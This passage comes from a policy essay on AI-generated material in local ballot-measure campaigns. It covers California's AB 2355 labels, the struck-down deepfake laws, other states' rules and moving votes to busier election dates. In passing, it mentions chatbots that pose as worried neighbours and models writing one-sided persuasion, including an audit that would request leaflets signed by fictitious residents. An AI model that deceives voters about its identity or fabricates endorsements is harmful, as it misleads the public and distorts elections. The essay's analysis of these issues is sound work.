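- An LLM can write every word of a leaflet, because the rule covers only images, audio and video.
- A resident who makes a fake image at home and shares it will usually escape the rule, which binds only people and groups that count as political committees under state law.
- Social media posts that cost a committee nothing but staff time appear to be exempt, unless it created the account just for political advertising.

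The first gap is the most serious for local measures, because a leaflet is the cheapest way to reach a whole town.

A separate California law bars anyone from using a bot online to influence a vote while misleading people about the fact that it is a bot. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists it among the state's existing rules. The law would presumably apply to a chatbot that poses as a neighbour worried about the sewer bond, but it still allows paid advocacy by chatbots that disclose they are artificial.

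The persuasion experiments suggest that such a disclosure might not help voters much. Participants in the presidential study knew they were talking to an AI, and some still changed their minds. But they had also heard that it was neutral, so the result doesn't show how they would have reacted to an honest label. Naming the sponsor may help more, since a resident who learns that a building contractor paid for a leaflet has a reason to discount it. California also requires many committees to name their largest donors, and the AI label goes above those names.

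People could also start to ignore labels if there were too many, so Bainbridge and Norton want to keep committees from labelling every trivial use of AI. If most advertisements carried the same warning, voters would learn almost nothing from it about which ones were deceptive.

Enforcement is at an early stage. Complaints about unlabelled advertisements led the FPPC to write the regulation, but staff at the ethics commissions in San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego said they had not yet run into specific problems. Committees must now keep copies of their advertisements and of any authentic image they fed into an AI system, so investigators can compare the two. Fines can reach $5,000 per violation, but a fine after the election doesn't change the result. The FPPC has asked the Legislature for $710,000 for software to detect AI-made content in campaign advertisements, GovTech reports.

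### Court rulings against stricter laws

California passed two stricter laws alongside AB 2355, and a federal judge struck down both in August 2025. One of them, AB 2655, would have required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive AI content about candidates around elections. X, Elon Musk's social media company, and others challenged the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The judge found that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed, and the two sides were still exchanging written arguments in March 2026, according to Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X.

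AB 2839 went further and let anyone who received a deceptive AI-made image, recording or video about an election sue the person who distributed it. Christopher Kohls had made a parody video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. He sued over the law minutes after the governor signed it, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented him.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) accepts that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections from such fakes. But the judge held that the law violated the First Amendment because California had not used the least restrictive means. The law punished content that might harm a candidate but not flattering fakes. He suggested that a narrower law might cover false statements about when, where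 or how to vote, and that the state could pay for public education or rely on people to rebut false claims.

Rebuttal is a reasonable answer in a race for governor, where reporters and opponents are watching. The judge also cited evidence about fact-checking on X, where users can add notes to misleading posts or ask the chatbot Grok about them. Both would probably work less well for a town's sewer bond, because few people would know enough to write a note and Grok would have little information to draw on. If courts insist on rebuttal, towns with no newspaper will need someone else to provide it, which strengthens the case for official guides and panels.

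The rulings cost voters on local measures less than they might seem to, because neither law was aimed at false claims about a measure:

| California rule | Status | False images about a local measure | AI-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2355, labels | In force | Yes, in committees' advertisements | No |
| AB 2655, removal by platforms | Struck down, on appeal | Only if they show a candidate or official | No |
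| AB 2839, ban on deceptive media | Struck down | Mostly not | No |
| Ban on bots that hide what they are | In force | No | Only if a bot misleads someone about being a bot |

Other states have the same gap. Ballotpedia's *15 deepfake bills enacted so far this year* (2026) counted 31 states with laws on political deepfakes, up from 28 a year earlier. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reported that 29 states had laws in effect by August and that courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's. That count evidently leaves out AB 2355. Most of the laws require labels, but a few ban deepfakes outright, including Maryland's, which applies all year.

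*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* explains that in most states, a candidate shown in a fake can sue to have it taken down. A fake about a bond measure may not depict anyone, so nobody may have a right to sue. Michigan's law applies to depictions of an individual's speech or conduct, so it might cover a recording of a school superintendent's cloned voice, but it wouldn't cover a fake photograph of an empty, half-built school. There are no federal rules on AI in elections to fill this gap, as Shapanka, a lawyer, notes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*.

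Laws that require AI labels may also fail in court. In September 2026 a federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its AI campaign ad law against a political committee and Dan Bartel, a former legislator who coordinates its advertising. The law bars campaigns from using AI to misrepresent a candidate's position (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*) and requires disclosures (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). The order protects only Bartel and the committee. Bainbridge and Norton think California's AB 2355 has avoided a challenge because it covers only paid advertising, bans nothing and puts no duties on platforms. Those limits make it easier to defend than the other California laws, but no court has yet upheld it.

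### Limits set by AI companies

AI companies could refuse to write deceptive campaign material without waiting for a state law to survive a First Amendment challenge. Their election partnerships don't address this. In the British study, commercial models argued for whichever side the researchers chose, so those companies' safeguards at the time did not stop ordinary one-sided persuasion.

A total ban on political persuasion would also be a poor rule, because it would stop a resident from getting AI help with a letter against the bond, while a well-funded campaign could still hire writers or run an open model on its own computers. A narrower rule against false identities, invented endorsements and hidden sponsors would do less harm to honest users. An outside auditor could test it by asking each company's models for 100 leaflets about an invented bond, half honest and half signed by residents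 who don't exist, and counting how many of each kind the models refuse to write.

### Moving the vote to a busier date

Changing the date of a local election can multiply the number of people who vote, while guides and labels leave it unchanged. In North Carolina's school board elections, average turnout was 15.4% in November of odd years and 69.3% in November of presidential years. Districts that vote on different dates also differ in other ways, but probably not by enough to explain a 54-point gap. The larger electorate would almost certainly be younger as well, because the people who already vote in every local election tend to be old.

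In a town with 20,000 registered voters, about 3,100 would vote on a bond in an odd year at those rates. About 12,900 would vote on it in a presidential year, after subtracting the highest rate of skipped contests that Shepardson and colleagues found. If the bond leads by 5 points, opponents need 78 voters to switch in the odd year and 323 in the presidential year. If 5% of the people they reach switch, opponents must reach about 1,560 voters in the odd year and 6,460 in the presidential year.

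The second figure would be much more expensive for a campaign that pays for stamps or canvassers, but might add little cost for one that relies on AI-written posts or a slanted web page. The change of date is therefore a better defence against old-fashioned campaigning than against the cheapest uses of AI.

The usual objection, that the extra voters know less about local questions, is partly right. Suppose 3% of regular local voters and 6% of occasional ones switch when reached. Opponents would then have to reach 2,600 people in the odd year, or 84% of everyone voting. In the presidential year, they would have to reach about 5,400, or 42%, if they could pick out the occasional voters. The number roughly doubles instead of quadrupling. These rates are invented, but they show how weaker prior opinions could cancel much of the protection that a bigger electorate gives.

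A false claim about a bond measure may attract less scrutiny in a November presidential election than in a quieter May election, even though more people vote in November. The presidential race takes up reporters' time and fills voters' mailboxes.

Residents who would pay for the bond still deserve a say, even if some of them know little about it, so the decision should not be left to the 15% who turn out in an odd year. It is better to inform residents before they vote. Washington mails every active voter a ballot, which helps because people can look up an unfamiliar question at home. A town that moves its bond vote to a presidential year could mail the two short arguments with the ballot.
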